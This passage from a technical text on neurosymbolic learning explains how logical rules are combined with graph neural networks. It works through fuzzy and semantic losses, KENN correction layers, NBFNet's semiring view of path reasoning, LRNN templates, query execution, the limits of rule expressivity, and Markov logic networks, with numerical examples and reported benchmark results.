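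$$L^s(\alpha, p) \;\propto\; -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

The formula α is the rule, p_i is the network's probability for fact i, and x is an assignment of true or false to every fact. The sum runs over the assignments that make the rule true. For papers A and C there are three of these:

| A about AI | C about AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
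| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

These probabilities add up to 0.73, so the semantic loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. The semantic loss and the product formula agree for a single rule of this form, but they differ when several formulas share facts. For example, if the rule also runs from C to A, the probability that both directions hold is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, while multiplying the two product values gives 0.68.

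This exactness takes a lot of computation. The version of the Citeseer citation graph often used to test rule methods has 3,312 papers and six topics. That makes 19,872 yes-or-no facts, too many for any program to list every assignment to them. Software instead compiles the rules into a compact circuit, which is itself a hard problem. He et al. simplified this by compiling each rule separately and combining the results, but their method still took about three times as much computation as their own fuzzy loss.

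### Why the loss denies the premise

The gradients of the product formula show what training will do to papers A and C. Write I for the truth value of the rule:

$$I = 1-a+ab, \qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial a} = -(1-b) = -0.9, \qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial b} = a = 0.3$$

Training can make the rule truer by raising b, the probability that C is about AI, or by lowering a, the probability that A is. The gradient is three times as large for a as for b, so training mostly lowers the probability of the premise. A step of size 0.1 along the gradient takes a from 0.3 to 0.21 and b only from 0.1 to 0.13. The semantic loss has the same value here, so it has the same bias.

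The imbalance grows as the predictions fall. Most papers are not about AI, so for most citations both predicted probabilities are near 0, where the gradient is close to −1 on the premise and 0 on the conclusion. The imbalance also affects rules that apply in both directions, as the citation rule does when a dataset doesn't record which paper cited the other. Adding the two versions of the rule gives a gradient of 2b − 1 on a and 2a − 1 on b. In the example these are −0.8 and −0.4, so both papers' predicted probabilities of being about AI fall. The loss raises a paper's probability for a topic only if its neighbour's is already above one half.

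When a prediction breaks a rule, the right correction is often to deny the rule's premise. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of the rule that all ravens are black. If a network reports a raven that is not black, it has probably got either the bird or the colour wrong. The bird is the likelier mistake, because most things that are not black are not ravens. To test this, they trained a network to read handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. They used the other 99% through rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". Without the rules, accuracy was 95.2%. The table shows five implications, their gradients at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and the accuracy with each.

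| If a then b | Truth value | Gradient on premise | Gradient on conclusion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − a + ab | 0.73 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 96.3% |
| min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.80 | −1 | 1 | 96.0% |
| max(1 − a, b) | 0.70 | −1 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.33 | −1.1 | 3.3 | 93.6% |
| 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 90.5% |

The two implications that mostly raise the conclusion made the network worse than having no rules. One implication has a gradient of −1 for the premise and 1 for the conclusion. Another differs only in that its gradient for the premise is 0, so it never lowers the premise, and it scored 5.5 points lower. With the product formula, 98% of the lowering went to premises that were false. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random digits are both zeros only once in a hundred pairs, and van Krieken and colleagues set 99% as the level a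 method must exceed to be clearly better than guessing. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) concludes from the same experiments that most of the useful inferences came from lowering premises and that research should embrace this kind of reasoning.

He and colleagues show how the same tendency can ruin a model. They made a dataset of shapes in which every circle was blue, every square was green, and so on, and gave the network labels for shape only. They then added one rule, either "blue things are circles" or "circles are blue". With either rule, the trained network stopped predicting blue for anything, although it had identified the colours correctly at the start. With one of the rules it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them. Most of the training examples were neither blue nor circles, and training on each one slightly lowered the probability the network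 gave to the rule's premise.

The two experiments are compatible. If a premise is usually false, denying it is usually correct. Denying it does harm when too little labelled data supports the premise where it is true.

### Correcting the imbalance

Van Krieken and colleagues pass the rule's truth value I through an S-shaped curve:

$$I' = \frac{(1+e^{s/2})\,\sigma\big(s(I-\tfrac12)\big)-1}{e^{s/2}-1}$$

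Here σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s sets how steep the curve is. The curve is nearly flat where the rule already holds. With s = 9, the gradient on the premise at a = b = 0 shrinks from −1 to about −0.1, while at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 it only changes from −0.9 to −0.82. The gradient on the conclusion shrinks by the same factor, so the three-to-one ratio remains for any one citation. But all the citations between papers that have nothing to do with AI now have less influence together. In the digit test, this version matched the plain product formula at 96.3% with one training algorithm and did better than it with a simpler one, reaching 97.3%.

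He et al. get a similar effect by changing how the penalties add up, either by squaring each penalty or by ignoring every penalty below a threshold. For the penalty 1 − I = a(1 − b) with b fixed at 0.1, the gradient on the premise a has size 0.9 whether a is 0.3 or 0.02. With squaring, it is 0.49 at a = 0.3 and 0.03 at a = 0.02, so a paper that is almost certainly not about AI counts about a fifteenth as much as one with a = 0.3.

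Their largest gain came on a task with strict rules. They arranged images from ten classes into sums, with each class standing for a digit, and wrote 100 rules such as "if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2, the answer is 07". With one labelled image per class, the ordinary fuzzy loss reached 19% accuracy, the semantic loss 68% and the threshold version 86%. On a second task, the rules only linked classes to broader groups ("sharks are fish"). With ten labelled images per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 44.5% with the fuzzy loss and 45.6% with the threshold version. Knowing that something is a fish doesn't identify which fish it is, so these rules added little information even when the loss was well balanced.

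Replacing "if" with "if and only if" would also discourage the network from denying premises. He and colleagues tried this in the sums task, and accuracy fell as they removed rules. If "circles are blue" is the only rule about blue things, the stronger version implies that every blue thing is a circle, which may be false.

None of these experiments used a graph, so their results support the corrections in general, but how much the corrections help a GNN is uncertain.

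### Correcting the predictions with a layer

The extra facts and the extra loss affect only training, so the network runs without the rule at test time. Tang and colleagues argue that such methods perform worse because they lose the information the explicit rules contain. A correction layer keeps the rule in the model. Daniele and Serafini (2022) extended one such layer, KENN, to graphs in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains*.

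KENN starts by rewriting the rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For the topic AI, "papers that cite each other share a topic" becomes

¬AI(x) ∨ ¬cites(x, y) ∨ AI(y)

The clause is true if paper x is not about AI, x does not cite paper y, or y is about AI. Each topic has one such clause.

The network below the layer gives each paper a score for each topic, and the sigmoid would normally turn these scores into probabilities. KENN changes the scores first. For each citation, it collects the scores of the three alternatives, reversing the sign where the alternative contains "not". It then divides a fixed amount of change among them using the boost formula

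$$\phi(z)_i = w\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_i is the score of alternative i and w is the weight of the rule. Suppose the network gives AI(a) a score of 2 and AI(c) a score of −0.5. The citation is known, so it gets a high fixed score, here 5, and w is 1.

| Alternative | Its score | Share of the change | New score of the fact | Probability of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is not about AI | −2 | 0.18 | AI(a): 2 − 0.18 = 1.82 | 0.88 → 0.86 |
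| a does not cite c | −5 | 0.01 | cites(a, c): 5 − 0.01 = 4.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| c is about AI | −0.5 | 0.81 | AI(c): −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.58 |

Paper C moves from "probably not AI" to "probably AI", and paper A barely changes. The boost formula raises the alternative that is already closest to true the most. The value of the Gödel "or" is the maximum of its parts, so the smallest change that increases it is to raise the largest part. The boost formula is a smooth approximation of raising only that part.

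The layer can therefore also lower the probability of the premise. If C's score were −4, the network would give C a probability of about 0.02 of being about AI. The shares would become 0.84 for "a is not about AI" and 0.11 for "c is about AI". The layer would lower paper A's probability from 0.88 to 0.76 and leave C's at about 0.02.

A paper usually has several citations, and each one proposes a change. KENN adds up all the changes to a paper's score before applying the sigmoid. Because every step is differentiable, training can adjust w along with the network's other weights. If the labelled data contradict a rule, its weight can fall towards zero and the layer will ignore it. With a rule in the loss, a person has to choose the strength in advance. (Methods that give rule weights a probabilistic meaning come later, as do layers that guarantee compliance, which KENN does not.)

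A single correction layer can push a score in opposite directions. Suppose A cites B and B cites C, A is probably about AI, C is probably not, and B is uncertain. The first citation raises B's AI score and the second lowers it, so the score changes little. Daniele and Serafini therefore stack several layers, each of which adjusts the scores from the previous one. If one citation has a slightly larger effect in the first layer, the next layer starts from the shifted score. In their experiments, accuracy rose with the number of layers and then levelled off, and they used three.

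### KENN against loss-based rules

Daniele and Serafini used the citation rule on Citeseer to compare their method with two others. Semantic Based Regularization puts the rules in the loss using fuzzy logic. Relational Neural Machines search for the most probable set of labels given the network's output and the rules, both at test time and after every training step. All three methods used the same small network, which classified each paper from its words alone. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to that network's accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits.

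| Share of papers in training | Loss, new graph | Search, new graph | KENN, new graph | Loss, same graph | Search, same graph | KENN, same graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The "new graph" columns are inductive tests, with no citations between training and test papers. The loss added less than one point in these tests because the rule had no effect once training ended. The "same graph" columns are transductive tests, so the loss could apply the rule to the unlabelled test papers during training, and it came close to the other two methods.

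KENN helped most when labels were scarce. In the new-graph setting, the network trained on 25% of the papers with the rule was about as accurate as the network trained on 50% without it. With 90% of the papers, KENN was less accurate than both the loss-based method and the search, and its gain in the new-graph setting was indistinguishable from zero. An average run took 8 seconds with KENN, 87 with the loss-based method, 216 with the search and 2.5 with the network alone.

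These gains measure what the rule adds to a network that has no other access to citations. A GNN already passes information along them.

### The same rule on top of a GNN

*Knowledge Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (Werner, Layaïda and colleagues, 2023) tests this directly with KeGNN, which places KENN's layers on top of two common GNNs. The graph convolutional network (GCN) combines the neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, and the graph attention network (GAT) learns how much each neighbour should count. For comparison, the paper also places the layers on an MLP, which ignores edges. Three of the datasets are citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), and the fourth, Flickr, links images that share properties. The rule was always that linked nodes belong to the same class. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent, over 50 runs for the citation graphs and 10 for Flickr.

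| Dataset | MLP | MLP + rule | GCN | GCN + rule | GAT | GAT + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.0 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.8 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| PubMed | 88.4 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| Flickr | 46.6 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.2 |

The rule significantly improved the MLP on all three citation graphs, by almost ten points on Cora. It did not significantly improve either GNN on any dataset, and in five of the eight comparisons the average went down slightly. On Cora, both plain GNNs beat the MLP with the rule by more than four points, so learning from the citations helped more there than adding this one rule.

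The learned weights support the same conclusion. On Citeseer, Werner and colleagues compared each topic's rule weight with how often neighbouring training papers share that topic. With the MLP, topics for which the rule held more often got higher weights, while with the GCN nearly all the weights were close to zero. During training, the plain GCN's predictions also came to follow the rule about as closely as those of the GCN with the rule. In the terms of the previous section, the trained GCN's vector already contained the information the rule could supply, so the rule added almost nothing.

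A small weight can therefore mean either that a rule is false or that the network already follows it. The correction layer also doesn't protect a GNN from misleading neighbours. When Werner and colleagues grouped the Citeseer papers by how many of their neighbours had a different topic, the GCN with the rule did no better than the plain GCN on papers with many such neighbours. The layer can reduce the rule's weight, but the GCN underneath still mixes in every neighbour's vector. The MLP with the rule did better on these papers than the GCN did.

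### Later tests of the same idea

These were small experiments on a few standard datasets with one simple rule, but a broader recent study had similar results. Sarkar and Paul tested eleven node-classification graphs, including Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with labels for 5% or 50% of the nodes. Instead of the fixed citation rule, they used a belief-propagation layer, which passes label probabilities between neighbours and can represent either a tendency for neighbours to share a label or the opposite. In the median case, the GNNs had already captured 99% of the benefit the layer could provide.

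A correction can still help when a node's label depends on its neighbours' labels in ways the input features don't reveal. A standard GNN passes features between nodes but predicts each node's label separately. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Probabilistic Reasoning on Graph Data*, Pojer, Passerini and colleagues (2025) built artificial data to isolate this case. They placed nodes on a 32 × 32 grid and drew each node's label, +1 or −1, from a model of magnetism. One parameter sets how strongly neighbours tend to agree or disagree, and another sets how much a node's own feature matters. When the second parameter is zero, the feature is the same at every node and gives the GNN no information about the labels.

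Their method does not assume that neighbours always share a label. It uses the nodes with known labels to estimate, for each part of the grid, what share of a node's neighbours have its label. It then searches for the set of labels that best fits both the GNN's probabilities and these estimates, changing labels as long as the fit improves. They report that this greatly increased the GNN's accuracy.

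However, the grid suits the method because agreement between neighbours varies smoothly across it, which makes the shares easy to estimate. Pojer and colleagues warn that the estimates will be poor on graphs where this agreement differs sharply between adjacent nodes. Sarkar and Paul tested on eleven real graphs, so their results are better evidence of what to expect from an ordinary dataset.

Werner and colleagues suggest that a correction layer would help more when rules are more complex and so harder for a GNN to learn. Their layer cannot yet be used to test this on most knowledge graphs, because it handles only one kind of node and one kind of edge, and it needs all the edges in advance, so it cannot predict missing ones. KENN itself accepts several relations, but its rules may contain at most two variables, so it cannot express the uncle rule, which has three.

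## Building message passing that applies rules

A designer can build a rule into the message passing, so that each layer matches one condition of the rule's body, instead of adding a correction layer to adjust the network's predictions afterwards. The R-GCN already has suitable layers, but its method of scoring a pair of entities loses the path between them.

### Why two separate vectors cannot follow a path

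Suppose the graph contains a second family with the same structure, given by the facts brother(Dan, Eve) and parent(Eve, Finn). A GNN whose inputs do not identify individuals gives Ben and Finn the same vector, because each has one parent, who has one brother. Any function that scores a pair from its two vectors must give uncle(Carl, Ben) and uncle(Carl, Finn) the same score. The network can therefore learn that Carl is somebody's uncle and that Ben has an uncle, but not that Carl is Ben's uncle.

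In *Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning* (2023), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for CompGCN, a close relative of the R-GCN. The rules CompGCN can learn combine conditions on the first entity with separate conditions on the second, as in "x and y have the same colour". On artificial graphs in which one relation followed a fixed rule with a connected body, CompGCN and the R-GCN each answered fewer than 7% of the test queries correctly.

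The remedy is to mark the entity in the question. To answer uncle(Carl, ?), the network starts with a nonzero vector at Carl and zeros everywhere else. After two layers, information from Carl has passed through Ann to Ben but has not reached Finn. The network then scores each candidate using only that candidate's vector, because it already describes the candidate's connection to Carl. Huang, Ceylan and colleagues (2023) call this conditional message passing in *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs*.

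Marking makes the network slower, because it must run again for every question, while an R-GCN runs once for the whole graph. But each run scores all the candidates for its question. On the FB15k-237 test set, an R-GCN took 18 seconds and a network with marking took 4 minutes. GraIL, an earlier method that cuts out a separate piece of the graph around each candidate pair, would have taken about a month.

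### Multiplying along paths and adding over them

The network in that timing test was the Neural Bellman-Ford Network (NBFNet) of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*. It generalizes the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a classic method for finding shortest paths. Give every edge a value, combine the values along each path with an operation ⊗, and combine the results of all paths from u to v with an operation ⊕. The algorithm does this in rounds:

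$$h_v^{(0)} = \begin{cases} 1 & v = u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \Big(\bigoplus_{(x,r,v)} h_x^{(t-1)} \otimes w(x,r,v)\Big) \oplus h_v^{(0)}$$

The large ⊕ runs over all edges that end at v, and w is the value of an edge. The symbols 1 and 0 stand for the neutral values of the two operations. For shortest paths, the symbol 1 means a distance of 0, and the symbol 0 means an infinite distance.

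Give Carl's family a fourth member, Paul, who is Ann's husband, Ben's father and Carl's friend. The facts are now brother(Carl, Ann), friend(Carl, Paul), wife(Ann, Paul), parent(Ann, Ben) and parent(Paul, Ben). Messages follow the arrows this time. If every edge has the value 1, ⊗ is multiplication and ⊕ is addition, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Carl | Ann | Paul | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
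| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ben's value of 3 is the number of paths from Carl to Ben: through Ann, through Paul, and through Ann and then Paul. The number of paths in a graph can grow exponentially with their length, but the algorithm never lists them. In round 3, Paul's node passes on a single 2 for two paths. This works because multiplying a sum by a number gives the same result as multiplying each term by that number and adding the products. Two operations with this property, along with suitable neutral values, form a semiring.

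Other semirings turn the same procedure into other algorithms. In the last two rows below, the truth values are 0.9 for brother(Carl, Ann) and 0.8 for parent(Ann, Ben).

| What Ben's number means | ⊕ | ⊗ | Value of an edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | + | × | 1 | 3 |
| Katz index (long paths count less) | + | × | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Length of the shortest path | min | + | 1 | 2 |
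| Truth of the uncle rule's body, Gödel logic | max | min | truth value | 0.8 |
| Truth of the uncle rule's body, product "and" | max | × | truth value | 0.72 |

For the uncle rule, the edge values must also depend on the round. Only "brother" edges keep their truth values in round 1, and only "parent" edges keep theirs in round 2, which is the last. In each round, all other edges count as 0. The procedure must also leave out the last term of the formula, which restores Carl's starting value in every round. Otherwise Carl's own children would get a high score in round 2 through "parent" alone.

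### What NBFNet learns

NBFNet replaces the single numbers with vectors of 32 numbers and learns the operations. Its standard form is

$$h_v^{(t)} = \text{AGG}\Big(\big\{\, h_x^{(t-1)} \odot (W_r q + b_r) \,\big\} \cup \big\{ h_v^{(0)} \big\}\Big)$$

where q is a learned vector for the relation in the question, which the network also places at the starting entity. W_r and b_r are learned for each relation r and each layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors slot by slot. The value of a "brother" edge can therefore be high when the question is about uncles and low when it is about employers. Because the weights differ by layer, the network can also distinguish a father's mother from a mother's father. AGG combines the messages and applies a linear transformation and an activation function. A small network turns the final vector into a probability.

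NBFNet's learned parameters aren't tied to particular entities, so a trained network can be applied to a family that wasn't in its training data. Zhu and colleagues also add a reversed copy of every fact so that paths can follow edges in either direction. During training, they remove any edge that directly joins the two entities in a question, to make the network use longer paths.

The activation functions break the semiring property, so NBFNet does not exactly compute a sum over paths, and Zhu and colleagues have no bound on the difference. Their experiments suggest that the property still matters. The table gives mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237 for three ways of combining a message with an edge and four ways of combining messages, one of which, PNA, is a learned mixture of several simple aggregations.

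| Message and edge | Sum | Mean | Max | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.377 | 0.383 |
| Multiplied | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.415 |
| Rotated | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.414 |

If we ignore activation functions, computing messages by addition and aggregating them by maximum forms a semiring, as does multiplying and then summing. Each scored best among the three simple aggregations for its message function. Adding and then summing does not form a semiring, and it scored worst of all. More layers helped up to a point, with scores of 0.345 for two layers, 0.409 for four, 0.415 for six and 0.416 for eight. Systems that learn rules as products of relation matrices, covered later, amount to NBFNet with plain multiplication and addition. The best of them, DRUM, scored 0.343.

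Marking the source seems to matter more than the choice of operations. Huang and colleagues tested many variants on graphs with new entities, counting how often the correct answer ranked in the top ten of 51 candidates. Variants that didn't mark the source with a distinct starting vector did significantly worse. With the source marked, an R-GCN-style message with a plain sum reached 85.0% on the smallest FB15k-237 test, against 80.1% for NBFNet's usual message with PNA. On the three larger tests, the R-GCN-style variant was less than two points behind.

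The gradients of an NBFNet also show which paths contributed most to a prediction. For the prediction that the film *Pearl Harbor* is in Japanese, the second-ranked path is a sensible soft rule, because the film has an actor of Japanese nationality and Japan's official language is Japanese. The top-ranked path goes through the same actor to Japan, then to the series *Yu-Gi-Oh!*, which comes from Japan, and then to that series' language. The ranking is approximate because Zhu and colleagues estimate a path's importance by summing the importance of its edges. It is useful for debugging but doesn't prove that the network follows a rule.

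### Writing the network as a set of rules

NBFNet learns which chains of relations matter. A person who already has a rule, or wants a shape other than a chain, can write the network itself as a logic program. This is the idea of Lifted Relational Neural Networks (LRNNs), which date from *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2015). PyNeuraLogic is the current software for using them from Python. The user writes a template, a set of rules with learnable weights:

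w : w₁ brother(x, y) ∧ w₂ parent(y, z) → uncle(x, z)

For each input graph, the software first finds every fact that the rules can derive, as a Datalog program would. It then builds a network with one unit for each fact and one for each grounding whose body holds. The unit for a grounding combines the weighted values of the facts in its body. Another unit pools all groundings of one rule that share a conclusion, and a final unit combines the different rules that lead to the same conclusion. All groundings of a rule share the same weights, which gradient descent adjusts. The unit for uncle(Carl, Ben) represents the pair, so the network preserves the path between Carl and Ben.

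An ordinary GNN layer takes two rules, as Šír shows:

W₁ h(u) ∧ edge(v, u) → h′(v)

W₂ h(v) → h′(v)

Here h(v) is node v's current vector and h′(v) is its next one. On the family graph with Paul, the first rule has five groundings, one per fact, and the second has four, one per person. Ann's arrows point to Paul and Ben, so her new vector combines their two messages with her own old vector. Writing the first rule once for each relation gives the R-GCN. *Beyond Graph Neural Networks with Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka, 2020) encodes a range of GNNs this way and checks the results and speed against specialized GNN software.

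The advantage over a GNN library is that the template can go further. A rule for six-atom rings is

bond(a, b) ∧ bond(b, c) ∧ bond(c, d) ∧ bond(d, e) ∧ bond(e, f) ∧ bond(f, a) → ring6(a, b, c, d, e, f)

where all six atoms must be different, since otherwise stepping back and forth along one bond would count as a ring. Further rules can compute a vector for each ring from its atoms and send it back to them in the next layer. This separates decalin from bicyclopentyl, the pair that plain message passing confuses. The rule has 24 groundings in decalin, because each of its two rings can start at any of six atoms and run in two directions, and none in bicyclopentyl.

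Longer rule bodies can have many more groundings, and the network grows with them. Some of the computation is redundant. For example, if four hydrogen atoms are bonded to one carbon, their units all compute the same value, so the software can compute it once and count it four times. Šír reports that this kind of compression can speed up even standard GNNs, though he adds that speed also depends on how well current hardware and software suit the computation.

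### Passing sets of entities through a query

Some questions, such as "Which universities do Turing Award winners in deep learning work at?", take several rule-like steps in sequence to answer. *Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Graph Neural Network Query Executor (GNN-QE), which answers such questions by passing fuzzy sets from step to step. A fuzzy set gives every entity in the graph a number between 0 and 1 showing how certain it is that the entity belongs to the set.

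In the example, one step starts from the Turing Award and predicts who won it, and another starts from deep learning and predicts who works in it. The model then combines the two sets with product fuzzy logic, which here means multiplying each person's two values. With three imaginary people:

| Person | Won the award | Works in deep learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
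| R | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The last step goes from people to universities. Each relation step is an NBFNet modified to start from many entities at once. Entity v begins with the vector x_v q, its membership in the incoming set multiplied by the vector for the relation. Here P starts with 0.81q and Q with 0.08q. After four layers, the network gives every entity a probability of being in the next set. A database search would miss a winner whose employer is not recorded, but the network can infer the employer from other facts.

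People can read the intermediate sets, unlike the query vectors of earlier methods. The model can estimate how many answers a question has by adding up the probabilities above 0.5. The values stay between 0 and 1, so the output of one operation is a valid input for the next. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (2023) calls this bounded range both the strength and the weakness of such methods. The result still depends on how the question is written, since joining a condition of value 0.9 to itself with "and" gives 0.81.

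The training questions come from a graph that the designers treat as complete, so the network can answer all of them by looking up recorded facts. When nothing prevented this, the network scored perfectly in training but did poorly on validation questions, whose answers depend on missing facts. Zhu and colleagues therefore randomly hide the edges that lead to an answer, and a probability of 0.25 worked best. For questions with a chain of steps, they also found the training signal for the early steps too noisy, so they trained only on the last step.

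Better relation steps lead to better answers to the whole question. On multi-step questions without "not" over FB15k-237, mean reciprocal rank was 0.209 with R-GCN steps, 0.225 with CompGCN steps and 0.268 with NBFNet steps.

### Which rules these networks can represent

Huang et al. and Qiu et al. independently showed that networks with a marked source can represent every rule that can be written in an extension of graded modal logic. Graded modal logic describes what a plain GNN can compute about a single node, and the extension adds labelled edges and a basic formula meaning "this node is the source". For each such rule, some choice of weights makes the network evaluate it correctly on every graph. Without a global readout, these networks can represent no other rules definable in first-order logic.

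Path rules fit the pattern. For the uncle rule, the first formula is "an edge of type brother arrives from the source", and the second is "an edge of type parent arrives from a node that satisfies the first formula". Rules can also put conditions on entities along the path or require two different paths to the same entity. Rules with paths of unlimited length still do not fit.

Rules also fail if two paths must share an entity in the middle. Suppose a professor has a conflict of interest with a conference if one of her students has submitted a paper to it and also sits on its committee:

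supervises(x, s) ∧ wrote(s, p) ∧ submitted(p, v) ∧ sitsOn(s, c) ∧ organizes(c, v) → conflict(x, v)

Suppose a professor has two students, Ada and Bo. In the first case, Ada has submitted a paper to conference 1 and sits on its committee, and Bo has done the same at conference 2, so the rule applies to both conferences. In the second case, the students have swapped committees. Neither has both roles at one conference, so the rule applies to neither conference. The network gives each conference the same vector in both cases, because each always has one paper and one committee member from the professor's students. Marking the professor does not help, because both students have the same relation to her, and adding reversed edges does not help either.

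Qiu and colleagues use U for the rule that requires the same student in both conditions, and T for the looser rule that allows two different students. On their artificial graphs, NBFNet answered every query correctly for chains, chains with side conditions, and T, but only 54.1% for U. GNN-QE's sets also lose track of which student links the professor to a conference. It can intersect the conferences that received papers from the professor's students with those that have her students on their committees, but this gives T, since the two students may differ. An LRNN template can state U directly, because each grounding refers to one specific student, but somebody has to write the rule first.

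Qiu and colleagues address this by giving a unique starting vector to every entity with more than d outgoing edges, so that the network can tell Ada from Bo. This raised NBFNet's accuracy on U to 83.8% and, on FB15k-237, raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32.0% to 33.2%. However, the network may then learn rules about particular entities. A rule that mentions Ada is useless at another university, and the vectors do not carry over to a graph with new entities.

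Huang and colleagues also extended the range of rules by adding a global readout like the one for node properties, which lets a rule refer to entities that no path connects to the source. In an artificial test that required a readout, networks without one did no better than chance, while those with one solved the task. On real data, a readout over all nodes lowered the top-ten score on the largest FB15k-237 test from 95.4% to 86.4%. A narrower readout, which summed only over entities that have the relation in question, gave 96.0%.

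### Counting the entities in the middle

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation*, tried to represent rules like U without labels. Their network, PN-GNN, first runs ordinary message passing from a marked source u. For each candidate v, it then pools the vectors of entities on paths between u and v in three groups: those one step from both, those one step from u and two from v, and those two steps from u and one from v. It combines the results with v's own vector before computing the final score.

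This separates the two cases in the conference example. Each student is one step from the professor and two from a conference. In the first case, only Ada lies between the professor and conference 1. In the second, both students lie between them. Yu and colleagues' proof uses a formula that gives max(0, 1 − n + 1), where n is the number of students in between, so the result is 1 for one student and 0 for two.

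The PN-GNN paper concludes that PN-GNN can learn the rule U and is strictly more powerful than networks like NBFNet. The second claim holds in the sense that PN-GNN separates graphs that the others cannot, but the first is too strong. Suppose Ada has submitted a paper to the conference and sits on its committee, and Bo has also submitted a paper. The rule applies, but there are two students in the middle, so the formula gives 0. No other weights would help in the version that the proof analyses, which has no reversed edges, because every pooled group would be the same if Ada had written both papers and Bo sat on the committee, and in that case the rule would not apply. The count also needs a sum, because the maximum, minimum and mean, which the paper lists as pooling options, cannot distinguish one student from two identical ones.

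The experiments used eight artificial datasets. PN-GNN and NBFNet both scored perfectly on five of them. On U, PN-GNN scored 69.9% and NBFNet 54.1%, while unique labels did better still, 21.6 points above NBFNet. The remaining two datasets repeat T and U with test entities that had no labels in training. On this version of U, PN-GNN scored 68.9%, unique labels 59.5% and NBFNet 56.8%. That version has only 74 test questions, so these scores amount to 51, 44 and 42 correct answers.

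The result on the new version of T is more surprising. PN-GNN scored only 60.0% and NBFNet about the same, though both can represent T and scored perfectly on the original dataset. There were just 83 training examples. The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training did not find them here.

The middle entities affected the results as the theory predicts. PN-GNN scored 48.7% on U, below NBFNet, when it used only the entities one step from both ends. With only the other two groups, it scored 69.9%, the same as with all three.

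On real data the gains were small. PN-GNN raised mean reciprocal rank over NBFNet from 0.415 to 0.423 on FB15k-237 and from 0.551 to 0.555 on WN18RR, a graph of relations between words. Unique labels gave 0.421 and 0.555. Part of PN-GNN's gain may come from its larger vectors, which held 64 numbers, because the NBFNet figures match the original ones, which came from vectors of 32. With new entities, where labels cannot be used, PN-GNN ranked the correct answer in the top ten more often than NBFNet on all eight versions of the two graphs, by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

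## Giving rules weights and inferring missing facts

The networks in the previous section learn how far to trust a rule, but they spread that trust over thousands of numbers, so nobody can read off how reliable the uncle rule is. An older approach gives each rule one explicit weight and computes the probability of each missing fact from all the rules and recorded facts together.

### Markov logic networks

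Richardson and Domingos introduced the Markov logic network in 2006 for rules that hold most of the time. It defines a probability for every *world*, meaning every way of marking each possible fact as true or false:

$$P(\text{world}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{l} w_l\, n_l(\text{world})\Big)$$

Here w_l is the weight of rule l, and n_l is the number of its groundings that are true in that world. A grounding is true unless its body is true and its head is false. Dividing by Z, the sum of the exponentials over all worlds, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each false grounding of a rule with weight w makes a world e^w times less probable, but not impossible.

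Suppose the uncle rule has weight 1.5, the graph records brother(Carl, Ann) and parent(Ann, Ben), and nothing else bears on whether Carl is Ben's uncle. The grounding holds in the world where uncle(Carl, Ben) is true, so that world's term is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, while the term for the world where it is false is e^0 = 1. The probability that Carl is Ben's uncle is 4.48/5.48 ≈ 0.82. The same calculation in reverse gives a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for a confidence of 0.8.

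That conversion works only for a rule that acts alone. Suppose a second rule, "a male sibling of a parent is an uncle", also has a confidence of 0.8 and always applies to the same pairs. With a weight of ln 4 each, the two rules together give a probability of 16/17 ≈ 0.94, although the second one adds no evidence. Weights of ln 2 each would give the correct 0.8, so the weights of overlapping rules have to be learned together.

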